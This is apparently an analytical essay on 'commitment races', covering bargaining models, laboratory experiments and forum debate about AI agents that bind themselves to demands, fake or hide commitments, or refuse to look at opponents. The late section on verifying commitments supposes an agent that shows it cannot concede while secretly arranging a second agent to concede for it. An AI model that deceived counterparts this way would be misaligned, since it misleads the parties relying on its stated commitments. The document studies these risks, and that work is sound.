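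People may not want to bind themselves fully. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen and colleagues (2024) let responders choose both a minimum acceptable offer and a penalty they would pay for accepting less. A responder who sets a minimum of 5 and a penalty of 2 is only partially committed, because accepting an offer of 3 still leaves a net gain of 1. Fewer than 40% of responders chose a penalty high enough to make the commitment fully credible, even though proposers offered more to those who did. Chlaß and Miettinen note that responders in that experiment also ignored information about whether the proposer had committed, so the risk of an impasse did not deter them from committing. Such inattention is worrying in agents that are less reluctant than people to bind themselves fully.

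### The incentive to bind more reliably

The models give fairly similar results when attempts to bind rarely work. Two agents seldom end up bound at once, so little of the surplus is lost. Their results differ when binding is nearly reliable. The collision rate can then be anywhere from zero to almost 100%, depending on what an agent gives up to bind itself, what each agent sees before it acts, and which equilibrium the agents expect.

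Weak binding is less reassuring if a collision is catastrophic. In the earlier example with hidden results and a 10% chance of success, suppose a collision leaves each side with −55 instead of 0. A free agent that has asked for 5 now backs down even from a demand for all 10, because holding out carries a 10% risk of losing 55. Asking for everything then becomes advantageous, and it is an equilibrium for both agents to do so. They still collide only 1% of the time, but those collisions lower each side's average from 5 to 4.4.

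Agents also have reasons to make weak binding stronger. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, an agent's average payoff in the example is 5(1 + its own chance of success)(1 − the other's chance), before the cost of binding. Suppose two agents can each choose between a device that works 10% of the time and one that works 90% of the time:

| | B's device works 10% of the time | B's device works 90% of the time |
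|---|---|---|
| A's device works 10% of the time | A gets 4.95, B gets 4.95 | A gets 0.55, B gets 8.55 |
| A's device works 90% of the time | A gets 8.55, B gets 0.55 | A gets 0.95, B gets 0.95 |

Each agent does better with the more reliable device, whichever device the other has, so both choose it and end up with 0.95 when they could have had 4.95. The agents therefore also race to improve their devices.

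That race depends on each side seeing whether the other's attempt worked. When results are hidden, an agent stuck with its demand gets the same average payoff as one that is free (4.95 each at a 10% chance of success), so an agent would gain nothing by secretly improving its device. If it could also fake the attempt itself, and real binding had even a tiny cost, the earlier argument about easy faking would apply and nobody would bind. The agents would still have to agree on a division, and Tatur shows that when nobody can bind, every division that leaves neither side worse off than no deal is an equilibrium.

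## When a few agents really are stubborn

The argument that nobody will bind assumes that agents bind themselves only to win concessions. But some agents may be stubborn for other reasons, like the purchasing agent with a fixed price ceiling, and never lower their demand whatever the other side does. In the example game, the responder can refuse everyone who demands 8 as long as stubborn agents make up less than 60% of them. That threshold applies only if a faker settles for 5 after the first refusal. If bargaining can continue, a faker can keep insisting on 8, and the longer it does, the more it looks like an agent that cannot give way.

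### How a 1% chance of stubbornness can be enough

Myerson analysed the simplest case in a 1991 textbook. Two sides take turns making offers. One is certainly flexible, and the other may be a stubborn type that always insists on the same share. As *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) summarizes the result, the side that may be stubborn gets the stubborn type's share almost at once if offers follow each other quickly. This holds however unlikely that side is to be stubborn. A claimant with a 1% chance of being stuck at 8 would therefore get about 8.

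Abreu and Gul's version of the proof runs roughly as follows:

1. The responder can take 2 now. It will hold out for another day only if it thinks the claimant has a fair chance of giving in soon.
2. If the claimant doesn't give in, the responder has to raise its estimate that the claimant is stubborn. Each disappointment raises the estimate by at least a certain factor.
3. The estimate cannot rise above 100%, so the responder can be disappointed only a limited number of times. There must be a last date by which it concedes.
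4. A flexible claimant that is close to this date will wait for its 8. The responder then has little reason to hold out just before the date either, so it concedes earlier. When offers are frequent, the same reasoning brings the concession forward almost to the start.

How long the claimant can hold out matters more here than the original odds that its commitment is real. The responder concedes even though it cannot tell a fake commitment from a real one, which weakens the argument that easy faking makes commitment races less dangerous. Massey reaches a similar conclusion for commitments that last only one round, at least in the equilibria Massey finds more convincing.

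### When either side might be stubborn

Abreu and Gul extend the analysis to cases where both sides may be stubborn. A flexible agent can pretend to be stubborn by making the same demand as a stubborn one. Any other offer reveals that it is flexible, while its opponent may still be stubborn. By Myerson's result, it then has to accept the opponent's terms almost immediately. Showing flexibility therefore amounts to conceding, so each side waits for the other to do it first, which game theorists call a war of attrition.

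Suppose both sides demand 8 out of 10, and each is stubborn with probability *z*. Each discounts the future at rate *r*, so a payoff loses a fraction *r* of its value per unit of time. A flexible agent can concede and take 2, or wait in the hope of getting 8. Waiting for a short time *dt* reduces the value of the 2 by 2*r* *dt*. If the other side concedes at rate *λ*, waiting brings an extra 6 with probability *λ* *dt*. The expected gain equals the loss when 6*λ* = 2*r*, so *λ* = *r*/3.

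Abreu and Gul's general formula gives the same answer. If the two sides demand shares *a* and *b* of the surplus, the first side concedes at the second side's discount rate times (1 − *a*)/(*a* + *b* − 1), which is 0.2/0.6 here. This is the rate the opponent expects when it doesn't know whether the first side is stubborn or flexible. Since stubborn agents never concede, flexible ones must concede somewhat faster than this to produce the overall rate.

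Flexible agents cannot hold out forever. The chance that a side is still holding out after time *t* is e^(−*rt*/3). This falls to *z* at *t* = 3 ln(1/*z*)/*r*, when only stubborn agents are left. If *r* is 10% a day and 1% of agents are stubborn, about half of these disputes end within ten days, but some last 138 days. A side that has held out for 69 days has a 10% chance of being stubborn, up from 1% at the start.

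Each flexible agent expects only 2, because conceding at once yields exactly 2 and no other option does better on average. Stubborn agents do very slightly worse, so the two sides together expect no more than 4 out of 10, and delay destroys about 60% of the surplus. Permanent deadlock accounts for very little of this loss, because both sides are stubborn in only *z*² of encounters, or one in 10,000 when *z* is 1%.

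The discount rate can also represent a risk that the opportunity disappears while the two sides are waiting. Suppose this risk is 10% a day and delay does no other harm. The agents then lose the whole surplus in about 60% of encounters, even though nearly all of them could have backed down at any time. Making both sides more patient doesn't help, because halving *r* makes them wait twice as long and they lose the same share.

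The argument about easy faking is still right that a flexible agent gains nothing by really binding itself, since imitation works slightly better. But by that argument each side should also get a payoff of 5. Here each gets 2, which is even less than the 3.2 that two agents expect when they race to bind themselves by letter.

### How more modest demands shorten the wait

The 60% loss requires two sides that are equally patient, equally likely to be stubborn and equally greedy. Suppose instead that one agent demands 8 and the other 7, with *z* still at 1%. Each would gain 5 if the other gave in. But the greedier agent could get 3 by conceding at once, and the other only 2, so the greedier agent loses more by waiting. Under Abreu and Gul's formulas, the greedier agent concedes at a rate of 0.4*r* and the other at 0.6*r*.

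At those rates, the flexible agents on the two sides would stop conceding at different times, which cannot happen in equilibrium. An agent that knew its opponent was stubborn would concede at once, so a flexible opponent would have waited for that moment instead of conceding. To make both sides stop at the same time, the greedier agent concedes at the very start with probability 1 − *z*^(1/3), or about 78%. The agent demanding 7 then expects 5.92 and the one demanding 8 expects 3, so only 11% of the surplus is lost. When one agent in 10,000 is stubborn, the loss falls to about 2%.

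Abreu and Gul prove that, apart from special cases such as exact ties, the loss disappears as stubborn agents become rarer on both sides at comparable rates. If stubborn agents make a wide range of demands, each side's share also approaches a limit inversely proportional to its discount rate. An agent that discounts the future half as fast as its opponent gets two-thirds of the surplus. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, points out that these shares correspond to the Nash bargaining solution.

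A flexible agent can pass as stubborn with a modest demand only if some stubborn agents make that demand too. If every stubborn agent demands 8, a flexible agent that demands 7 reveals that it is flexible. So a population whose stubborn agents all make the same aggressive demand is more dangerous than one whose stubborn agents make different demands. Abreu and Gul describe a model by Compte and Jehiel with two sides in equal positions, in which flexible agents imitate the most modest stubborn demand above half of the total. The loss is about 10% if that demand is 5.5 and about 60% if it is 8.

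Exact ties between people would be a coincidence, but they may be common between AI agents, because two copies of one model could easily have the same patience, beliefs about stubbornness and default demand.

### Choosing a demand before knowing whether one is stuck

In Abreu and Gul's model, stubborn agents have their demands from the start. In Kambe's *Bargaining with imperfect commitment* (1999), agents first choose their demands, and each then has a small chance of becoming stuck with its own. According to Tatur, both sides in Kambe's model propose the same deal and settle immediately, and they would fight a war of attrition only if one of them asked for more.

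This follows from the concession rates. Suppose two equally placed agents plan to ask for 5 each, and one considers asking for 8 instead. That would make it the greedier side, so it would have to concede, and conceding to a demand for 5 yields 5. By asking for 8, it therefore gains nothing if it remains flexible and loses a little if it gets stuck. It does better to ask for 5, and neither agent has a reason to wait.

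This result depends heavily on when agents learn whether they will be stuck. Massey notes that if Kambe's agents knew before making their demands, the peaceful equilibrium would still exist, but so would a continuum of others. An unusual demand would then carry information about the agent making it, and the theory places few limits on what the other side may conclude from a demand it never expected.

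An AI agent could become stubborn either before or after it makes an offer. An agent whose operator wrote a minimum price into its instructions is stubborn before bargaining starts, as in Abreu and Gul's model, so it matters whether the operator picked a moderate figure. An agent might instead make an offer and then find that its operator has gone offline, so nobody can approve a concession. That case is closer to Kambe's model, and it gives the agent itself a reason to pick a moderate figure.

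### When stubbornness has to be a choice

A small chance of stubbornness has a large effect in these models, so it matters where that chance comes from. *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (Adolph and Wolfstetter, 1996) examines this question in an older theory about chain stores. A monopolist operates in a series of towns, and in each town a potential rival decides whether to enter. If a rival enters, the monopolist can either fight, which hurts both of them, or share the market.

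The monopolist gains nothing by fighting in the last town, since no rivals are left to scare off. The last rival therefore enters, which makes fighting pointless in the town before it too, and so on back to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because one would expect a real monopolist to fight early on. Kreps and Wilson resolved it in 1982 by adding a small probability that the monopolist is a type that always fights. A flexible monopolist then imitates that type, and rivals stay out until near the end.

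Others had suggested that such a monopolist might have committed itself to fighting, and Adolph and Wolfstetter checked whether it would choose to. In their model, there is a small chance that the monopolist has a commitment device, too small to deter a rival by itself. If it has one, it picks a complete plan for all the towns and cannot depart from it. Rivals see a signal of the plan that is nearly always right, but any plan could produce any signal.

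In the only equilibrium outcome, every rival enters and the monopolist never fights. Adolph and Wolfstetter prove this by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium plan involves fighting somewhere. As in Bagwell's game, rivals already know the equilibrium plan, so the signal tells them nothing.
2. Take the last town where the plan calls for a fight. Rivals in later towns will enter anyway, so the fight is worth planning only if it keeps this town's rival out for certain. Otherwise, the monopolist would do better to leave the fight out of its plan, and nobody would notice.
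3. A monopolist without a device imitates the plan in all earlier towns, because that keeps this rival out. The rival has therefore learned nothing about which kind of monopolist it faces.
4. With no new information, the rival still thinks a fight is unlikely, and it enters. This contradicts step 2, so the plan cannot include any fights.

This supports the argument about easy faking for agents that choose whether to bind themselves. If they do so only when it benefits them, and others see the result with a little noise, a rare ability to bind cannot support a reputation for toughness. This does not apply to agents that are stubborn without having chosen to be, and Kreps and Wilson's solution still holds for them.

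The proof also rules out commitments to a random plan. Adolph and Wolfstetter acknowledge that Bagwell's game has an equilibrium with randomized play that preserves the value of commitment, and that their own game may have a similar one. They prefer their equilibrium because each player would strictly lose by departing from it. That seems a weak reason to expect their equilibrium in practice, given how the students in Huck and Müller's experiment behaved.

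### People bargaining among stubborn computers

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory, using computer players as the stubborn types. Two players each stated a demand. If the demands were incompatible, they entered a war of attrition in which each repeatedly chose between insisting and giving in. As the theory predicts, participants imitated the computers' demands, and high demands were much more common when computer players were present. Some participants, however, opened by asking for only a third, which Embrey and colleagues interpret as a wish to avoid conflict.

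*The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) reports a bargaining experiment with 392 participants and seven versions of the game. Players took turns making offers over a sum that shrank by 10% after each round, and they could change their demands as they went along. In some versions, participants knew that each of them had a 25% chance of facing a robot that always demanded 70%. In some, either player could also walk away, which gave each player a third of the remaining sum.

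The results for the four main versions, leaving out the first three games that each person played, were as follows:

| | Opening demands above two thirds | Average delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, no walking away | about 45% | 1.6 |
| Robots, walking away allowed | 13% | 0.3 |
| No robots, no walking away | 11% | about 1 |
| No robots, walking away allowed | 10% | about 0.4 |

Robots made people much more aggressive, but only when nobody could walk away. The option to leave removes the reason to imitate the robots. A player facing a demand for 70% gets 30% by conceding and 33% by leaving, so it will not concede to anyone who makes that demand. In the example game, the responder would need an alternative worth more than 2 to have the same reason to refuse a demand for 8. Such an alternative helps the responder, whereas in Massey's model the claimant's alternative made commitment more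 likely to win.

Participants lost roughly a tenth of the sum whether or not they could walk away, because those who could also walked away from offers worth more than a third. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unfair splits. AI agents that care only about their own payoff would not walk away from such offers, so they might keep the savings from faster agreement.

About 10–13% of the human participants seem to have been stubborn themselves. They kept demanding more than two thirds in later games, although opponents regularly rejected these demands. According to the theory, other participants should have imitated these people when there were no robots, but hardly anyone did. Heggedal and colleagues think the reason is that everybody knew what the robots would demand, but nobody could be sure what a stubborn person would demand, or that others had the same figure in mind.

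Another version tested whether people simply liked being able to hide among the robots. Players learned after the game whether their opponent had been a robot or a human. Imitation changed by less than one percentage point, so embarrassment does not seem to have mattered much. A separate version had no robots and let participants demand only 50% or 70%. The 70% demand became 15 percentage points more common, but the increase was significant in only one of two statistical tests.

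The experiments confirm that people imitate stubborn opponents, though the losses were far smaller than the theory's worst case. The formula gives a loss of at least 40% when two equally placed sides both demand 70%. Fewer than half of the participants imitated the robots even under the most favourable conditions. AI agents that reason more consistently about their own interests might imitate more often.

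### Where stubborn AI agents could come from

None of these models or experiments concerns AI agents bargaining with each other, so we can only infer how stubborn such agents will be. Abreu and Gul say that an inflexible demand may reflect a rule of thumb or a bargaining convention, and software follows many rules of that kind. Fixed price limits are one source of inflexible demands. Training is another, since it may reward a model for holding firm until the model does so even when this no longer helps it. An older program may also have no procedure for lowering its demand.

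Competition may not weed such agents out, even though they sometimes end in deadlock. Heggedal and colleagues cite a result by Abreu and Sethi (2003) that stubborn types can survive evolutionary pressure if carrying out more complicated strategies lowers flexible players' payoffs even slightly and some of the stubborn types make demands compatible with each other. For AI agents, the computing time needed to reason about each opponent could lower payoffs in this way.

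If training is what makes agents stubborn, copies of a single model are probably all stubborn or all flexible. The first copy to give way would then reveal that the others are flexible too, and they could no longer pass as stubborn. This wouldn't happen if the stubbornness came from instructions that differ between customers. If one seller's agent gives way, buyers learn little about the limits another seller has set for the same model.

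A developer could also benefit from deliberately making some of its agents stubborn. Suppose two developers' agents always demand 8 from each other, and 10% of A's agents but only 1% of B's are stubborn. By Abreu and Gul's formula, B's flexible agents concede at once 90% of the time. A's agents then average about 7.4, compared with 2 if both developers had 1% stubborn agents. If agents can choose their demands before learning whether they are stuck with them, as in Kambe's model, the same formulas give A 6.67 and B 3.33, a smaller but still considerable advantage for A.

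B has the same incentive. If it also raises its share of stubborn agents to 10% and everyone still demands 8, both sides are back at 2, and permanent deadlocks rise from one encounter in 10,000 to one in a hundred. The advantage of being more likely to be stubborn shrinks when stubbornness is very rare. Tatur points out that in Kambe's model, being three times as likely to be stubborn makes no difference in the limit as both probabilities approach zero, because the split depends on the ratio of their logarithms. If one side's probability is one in a million and the other's is three in a million, the first gets 4.79 and the second gets 5.21.

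This race can happen even if no one can verify an individual agent's commitment. Opponents only have to believe the figure for the developer's agents as a group, and a long public record of disputes could support that figure.

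## Ignoring all claims is itself a policy that can collide

A responder may ignore claims of commitment because it believes few claimants are bound, in which case it will start to concede if it learns otherwise. Or it may follow a rule of refusing no matter what it learns, so that nobody gains by committing against it. The argument that easy faking ends the race requires only the belief, but people who advise agents to ignore threats usually mean the rule. A rule that an agent follows even when it would do better to concede is itself a commitment, and it can collide with other commitments, including the fixed demand of an agent that never meant to race.

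### Refusing to look

The commenter under *The Commitment Races problem* who called commitments useless unless others learn of them also suggested that an agent can defend itself by avoiding learning of them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel leaves the other no choice but to swerve. But if the other driver puts on a blindfold first, throwing out the wheel achieves nothing, and if both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. An AI agent could similarly refuse to read messages or inspect code.

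The commenter then added a scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. A driver with a blindfold and a scanner can still react to how the other drives, but not to what has happened to the other's steering wheel.

Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner loses to a driver with only a blindfold, who cannot react to anything. The better choice depends on what each driver expects of the other. If both expect the other to use a scanner, both may go without one and crash. The commenter answered that a blindfolded driver can still swerve, and that going without a scanner helps only if the other driver knows about it. Kokotajlo thinks this makes the blindfold much like a commitment, because the driver resolves to act on prior beliefs and hopes that the other will notice and adapt.

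The example game supports Kokotajlo's argument. Suppose responders can verify commitments perfectly. A responder that looks at the claimant's commitment gets 2 if the claimant has committed to demanding 8. A responder that refuses to look and insists on an even split gets 5 if the claimant finds out about the refusal before committing, but 0 if the claimant has already committed. Refusing to look is worthwhile if more than 40% of claimants find out in time. A claimant that can't find out in time should commit if more than 62.5% of responders look.

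Both conditions can hold at once. Suppose 30% of responders refuse to look, and half of all claimants must decide before they can find out which kind of responder they face. Those claimants average 5.6 if they bind and 5 if they stay moderate. Responders average 2.5 if they refuse to look and 2 if they look. Binding early and refusing to look are therefore each the better choice, yet they lead to collisions in 15% of all encounters.

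A commitment to ignore demands also has to be verifiable. An agent can say that it has stopped reading messages as easily as it can say that it has deleted its ability to concede. If agents can't verify any commitments, claimants won't believe that a responder is ignoring demands, but the responder has no need to ignore them, because no convincing commitment backs them. The problem arises when agents can verify a commitment to a demand but not a commitment to ignore demands. Responders then see real commitments and can't credibly show that they are ignoring them.

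### People who could choose not to see

In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested whether people understand the value of not looking at another player's demand. They recruited 254 people at the University of Copenhagen to play 15 rounds with randomly drawn partners. In each round, the first mover demanded part of 100 points, and then the second mover made a demand. If the demands added up to more than 100, both got nothing.

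In the main version, the second mover first decided irrevocably whether to see the coming demand, and the first mover learned of this decision. A second mover who looks can be exploited, because a selfish first mover can demand 99 and leave 1. If the second mover won't see the demand, an even split is the natural demand for both. In another version, the first mover did not learn what the second mover had decided. Looking away then cannot influence the demand and prevents the second mover from adapting to it.

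| Second mover's choice | First mover's average demand | First mover earned | Second mover earned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks away, and the first mover knows | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 | 92.4 |
| Looks, and the first mover knows | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| Looks away, and the first mover doesn't know | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 | 45.2 |
| Looks, and the first mover doesn't know | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 80.3 |

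Looking away raised the second mover's earnings by about 15 points, without lowering the first mover's, when the first mover knew about it. When first movers didn't know, they asked for almost 60 on average, second movers who had looked away asked for 49, and the pairs lost more than half of the money.

Second movers took a long time to learn this. Fewer than 40% looked away at the start of the main version, and more than 85% did so near the end. In the version with hidden decisions, most people chose to look from the first round, and the share who looked away settled at around 10%. Poulsen and Roos found that people in the main version learned partly from their earnings in earlier rounds in which they had looked away.

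The reasoning is short, so AI agents may not need fifteen rounds to work it out. But quick reasoning wouldn't help a responder whose opponent makes its demand before it can know about the blindfold, as in the costly version of the experiment. The main version also depended on the even split as a fallback. When the second mover looked away, nearly nine in ten players on each side asked for exactly 50, but AI agents may lack that fallback.

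### The threat-fulfiller and the threat-ignorer

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described what can happen when a policy of ignoring threats meets a policy of carrying them out. He counts something as a threat only if carrying it out would be worse for both sides. A threat-fulfiller always carries out its threats, and a threat-ignorer always ignores threats, even when it knows this will leave it worse off.

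Parfit imagines people who are transparent, meaning that they can't deceive one another, so their commitments are fully verifiable. If everyone else acts only in their own interest, a person gains by becoming a threat-fulfiller. They can refuse to cooperate unless they get the largest share of the benefits, and the others will give in. The others can protect themselves by becoming threat-ignorers. A threat-fulfiller won't threaten someone who will visibly ignore the threat, because they would then have to carry it out at their own expense.

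In Parfit's story, two people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and uses a bomb that could destroy the island to force the other to work as a slave. Killing the bomb's owner would not help, because the bomb explodes unless its owner regularly dials a secret number. The slave escapes by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. But the bomb's owner momentarily forgets this and repeats the usual threat to get a coconut. The slave refuses, the owner carries out the threat, and both die.

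Parfit uses the story to argue that it can be rational to acquire a disposition even though acting on it is sometimes irrational. The story matters for commitment races because both islanders had good reasons to adopt their policies, yet a moment's forgetfulness was enough to kill them. Ignoring threats protects an agent only while the other side remembers that policy.

Whether consistently ignoring demands is better than giving in depends on how often the other side forgets the policy and how bad the resulting collision is. Suppose ignoring demands yields 5 when the other side remembers the policy, and giving in yields 2. If a collision leaves each side with 0, ignoring is better as long as the other side forgets in fewer than 60% of encounters. If a collision leaves each side with −55, the limit is 5%. When agents cannot verify each other's policies, the other side may never have known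 about the policy, which has the same effect as forgetting it.

Even transparent agents have an incentive to hurry. Parfit remarks that the bomb's owner was foolish not to have threatened in advance to take no notice if the slave became a threat-ignorer. That threat would have made the change much more dangerous for the slave. An agent that wants protection from threats therefore gains by adopting its policy before anyone threatens to punish it for doing so.

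### Refusing just often enough

An agent doesn't have to ignore every unfair demand to make such demands unprofitable. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to *The Commitment Races problem*, suggested accepting them slightly too rarely for the claimant to gain from them. If the claimant demands 6 out of 10 and the responder thinks 5 is fair, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then yields slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, which is no better than asking for 5. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help, because the responder refuses just as often no matter when the claimant committed. Yudkowsky concluded that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent.

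If the responder accepts a demand for 6 almost exactly 5/6 of the time, a claimant committed to that demand averages 5 and the responder averages 4 × 5/6 = 3.33, so together they lose 1.67 of the 10. The responder gets only 0.67 less than the 4 it would get by always conceding. For other demands above an even split, the acceptance rate is 5 divided by the demand, and the responder's loss is never more than about 0.86. If a collision leaves each side with −55, refusing a demand for 6 about one time in 61 is enough to bring the claimant's average down to about 5, and the responder gives up just under 1 on average.

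The policy also makes honest disagreements about fairness less likely to end in conflict. In the earlier example, where one agent asks for 6.25 and the other thinks 5 is fair, bargaining would break down about 20% of the time, whereas a commitment to punish every such request would make conflict certain.

But the policy is designed for a claimant that gets nothing if the responder refuses. In the example game, an unbound claimant can fall back on 5 after a refusal, so a faker gains whenever the responder accepts. The table shows the results of demanding 8 at different acceptance rates. The last column gives the share of other responders that would have to concede every time for binding to be better than staying moderate.

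| Demand for 8 accepted | Bound claimant gets | Responder gets from a bound claimant | Faker gets | Binding pays if more than this share always concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 6% |
| 50% of the time | 4.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 25% |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 62.5% |

If responders cannot tell bluffers from agents that have really committed themselves, accepting 60% of demands discourages commitment but rewards bluffing. Refusing every demand is the only way to remove that reward, but it causes a collision with every agent that really is committed. Accepting 60% of demands therefore works best where agents can verify commitments, which is also where they have the most reason to race to commit first.

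A responder that accepts 60% of the time is just below the break-even rate of 62.5%, so a few responders that always concede are enough to make binding worthwhile again. Refusing more often would deter claimants more reliably, but it would also do more damage when a responder met a bound claimant anyway.

### What if the other side doesn't adapt?

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls this kind of proposal the Fair Policy and argues that it doesn't solve the problem by itself. The policy protects an agent from others that adjust their demands to it. But other agents may refuse to adjust because, like the fair agent, they think adjusting invites exploitation. They may expect most agents to comply with an unconditional demand, and commit to one before they learn what policy they face. An agent committed to a high demand can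 cite its commitment as a reason for others to accept, just as the fair agent cites its own as a reason for others to ask for less.

An agent could also make a commitment aimed at the Fair Policy. Suppose it thinks 6 is its fair share and commits to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness leaves it less. It punishes the others to make them give up their standard of 5, while they use random refusals to make it give up its standard of 6. Both sides lose if neither responds to the other's incentives.

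The policy would still work if nearly all capable agents adopted the same one, but DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that they will. AI systems may face high-stakes bargaining before they are especially good at it. Two agents can also share a theory of rational choice but notice different evidence or model the situation differently. And the most effective way to bargain depends on the opponent, so agents that have dealt with different opponents may learn different methods. Still, DiGiovanni doesn't expect very aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand.

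Kokotajlo answered a similar objection by distinguishing exploitation from harm. Exploitation requires the exploiter to gain, so nobody can use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them. Other agents can still harm it if they have already committed to hurting anyone who refuses. Whether its policy is worthwhile then depends on how many such agents it will meet, and a commitment race could produce some.

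Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic about the number. Binding oneself to exploit others looks attractive if they respond only to consequences, but it leads to many fights if they have defences against exploitation. People have such defences, including anger and norms of fairness, and AI systems may pick them up in training. Kokotajlo therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that properly rational agents would probably avoid disaster. He worries that developers may build something else, either because they follow textbook theories in which an agent always makes the best response to what others do, or because an AI system binds itself at an early, less capable stage.

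Language models don't seem to be converging on a single bargaining policy. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analyses more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game-theoretic scenarios. Different model families reacted in opposite ways to the same instructions to be rational, and they differed markedly in how readily they forgave or exploited others. The models did cooperate with a stranger as much as with a copy of themselves when the stranger's choices were as correlated with their own as the copy's were. Agents that reason this way might coordinate on a fair policy if they believed that others reasoned like them, but the differences between families give them reason to doubt that.

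The results are not much better when the stakes are high. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 2,009 scenarios, including versions of Chicken. The models chose socially beneficial actions only 62% of the time. That figure covers several kinds of game and doesn't measure how models respond to commitments, so it is only weak evidence about commitment races, but it suggests that we shouldn't count on models to coordinate well by default.

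### Agents that predict each other

Kokotajlo pointed out that the argument that commitments are easy to fake doesn't apply if agents can simulate each other accurately, because bluffing is then impossible. The commenter who proposed the blindfold replied that either side can decline to simulate the other, so that the other's commitments can't influence it. Kokotajlo objected that this works in only one direction. If A declines to simulate B, B can still simulate A, and may give way on seeing that A has committed itself without looking at B. Declining to simulate can therefore help an agent win the race.

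If both agents ignore each other's claims, they have to rely on what they already believe. DiGiovanni makes this point about "updateless" agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything about the other side. These agents can avoid some foolish commitments, for example by considering solutions they had overlooked. But two agents that avoid learning about each other's demands are back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves.

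Suppose each agent in the example game thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will bind itself to 8. Binding then yields 4 on average, and staying moderate yields 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, so both bind themselves and collide. They would have stayed moderate if each had put the chance above 60%, but neither could correct its estimate without considering the other's claims, which it had resolved to ignore.

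The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) at first treated declining to simulate the other side as a solution. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.) The post argued that agents are under no real time pressure, because an agent only has to commit before it simulates the other side and can think for as long as it likes first. Each side knows that the other will also commit before simulating, so both have a reason to choose demands that are likely to be compatible.

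The post also proposes graded punishments, so that a slight overlap doesn't destroy everything. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side's losses trigger more punishment of the other, until both end up with 47%. The further punishment is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in case the other asked for only 30%, and still keep 49% if it guessed wrong.

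Under this rule, a small overlap loses little, but the loss grows quickly as the overlap does. If both sides demand 55%, each gets 35%. If both demand 60%, each gets 20%, and if both demand two thirds, neither gets anything. The author expected superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid large overlaps. That might be true of agents that share a standard of fairness, but it is less clear for others.

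Within days, the author had become less confident. The author first worried that an agent deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other side accurately, and so come under its influence too early, but still gave the solution a 75% chance of working. Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw involving what the post calls a "rock with an ultimatum", an agent so rigid that negotiating with it is pointless.

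Suppose an agent that has committed to refusing unfair demands considers making an exception for any rock that became one without knowing about the exception. In the example game, giving in to such a rock gets the agent 2 instead of 0. The exception also seems to leave incentives unharmed, because nobody can become a rock in response to an exception they don't know about. But if sensible agents all add this exception, an agent that binds itself in ignorance gets 8. Thinking less before committing becomes an advantage again, and the race returns. Kokotajlo had earlier given a similar warning that an agent drawing up exceptions to its commitments may end up making one for whoever would threaten it regardless.

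The exception requires the agent to know what the rock knew when it bound itself. Even if a simulation shows that an agent is bound now, its history may be hidden, and an agent that became a rock deliberately would want to look like one that did so in ignorance. A commenter under the 2025 post argued that refusal is therefore sensible, because if most rocks were once agents that wanted unfair deals and then hid their origins, others will learn to suspect and refuse all rocks, and becoming one will stop being profitable.

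The author found this plausible but not certain. Refusing deters an agent from becoming a rock only if that agent anticipates the refusal, and that agent may be too simple to simulate the one that refuses. The author suggested that a complex agent's decisions might still rest on simple reasoning that a simpler agent could anticipate. Even if so, a responder that refuses all rocks will also collide with those that never tried to exploit anyone, such as the purchasing agent with a fixed price ceiling.

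## How far AI agents' commitments can be checked today

How well others can verify an AI agent's commitment depends on how the agent has bound itself. If a language model just announces that it will not back down, nobody can tell whether it still could. If the agent acts through a program whose code others can read, they can check part of the claim. Others can verify the most when every relevant action must pass through a system that both sides have inspected, but even then they can verify only the actions that the system controls.

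### What an agent arranged beforehand

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 survey from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that AI systems built by training large neural networks may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. This casts doubt on the assumption, common in early writing on AI safety, that advanced AI systems would read each other's source code or let a trusted third party read it. Early AI systems might therefore be bad at making credible commitments even if they were far more capable than people in other ways. Later systems could redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, if being believed were valuable enough.

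Even then, an agent could secretly change something in its surroundings before it makes itself transparent, and ruling this out would take a lot of resources. Suppose a claimant shows that it has deleted its own ability to accept less than 8, but last week it instructed a second agent to accept 5 on its behalf if the talks stall. What the responder sees is accurate, but the claimant can still back down through the second agent. The test's *f* can therefore stay high however carefully the responder examines the claimant itself.

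The survey also covers methods that rely less on reading the other agent. A group of agents could jointly build a more capable system to judge their commitments, though running it might use up more than they would gain from being believed. Agents could also rely on mutual acquaintances. If A shares much of its design with B, and B has a long history with C, B can vouch for C to A. Simple automatic devices are easy to understand but handle unforeseen events badly.

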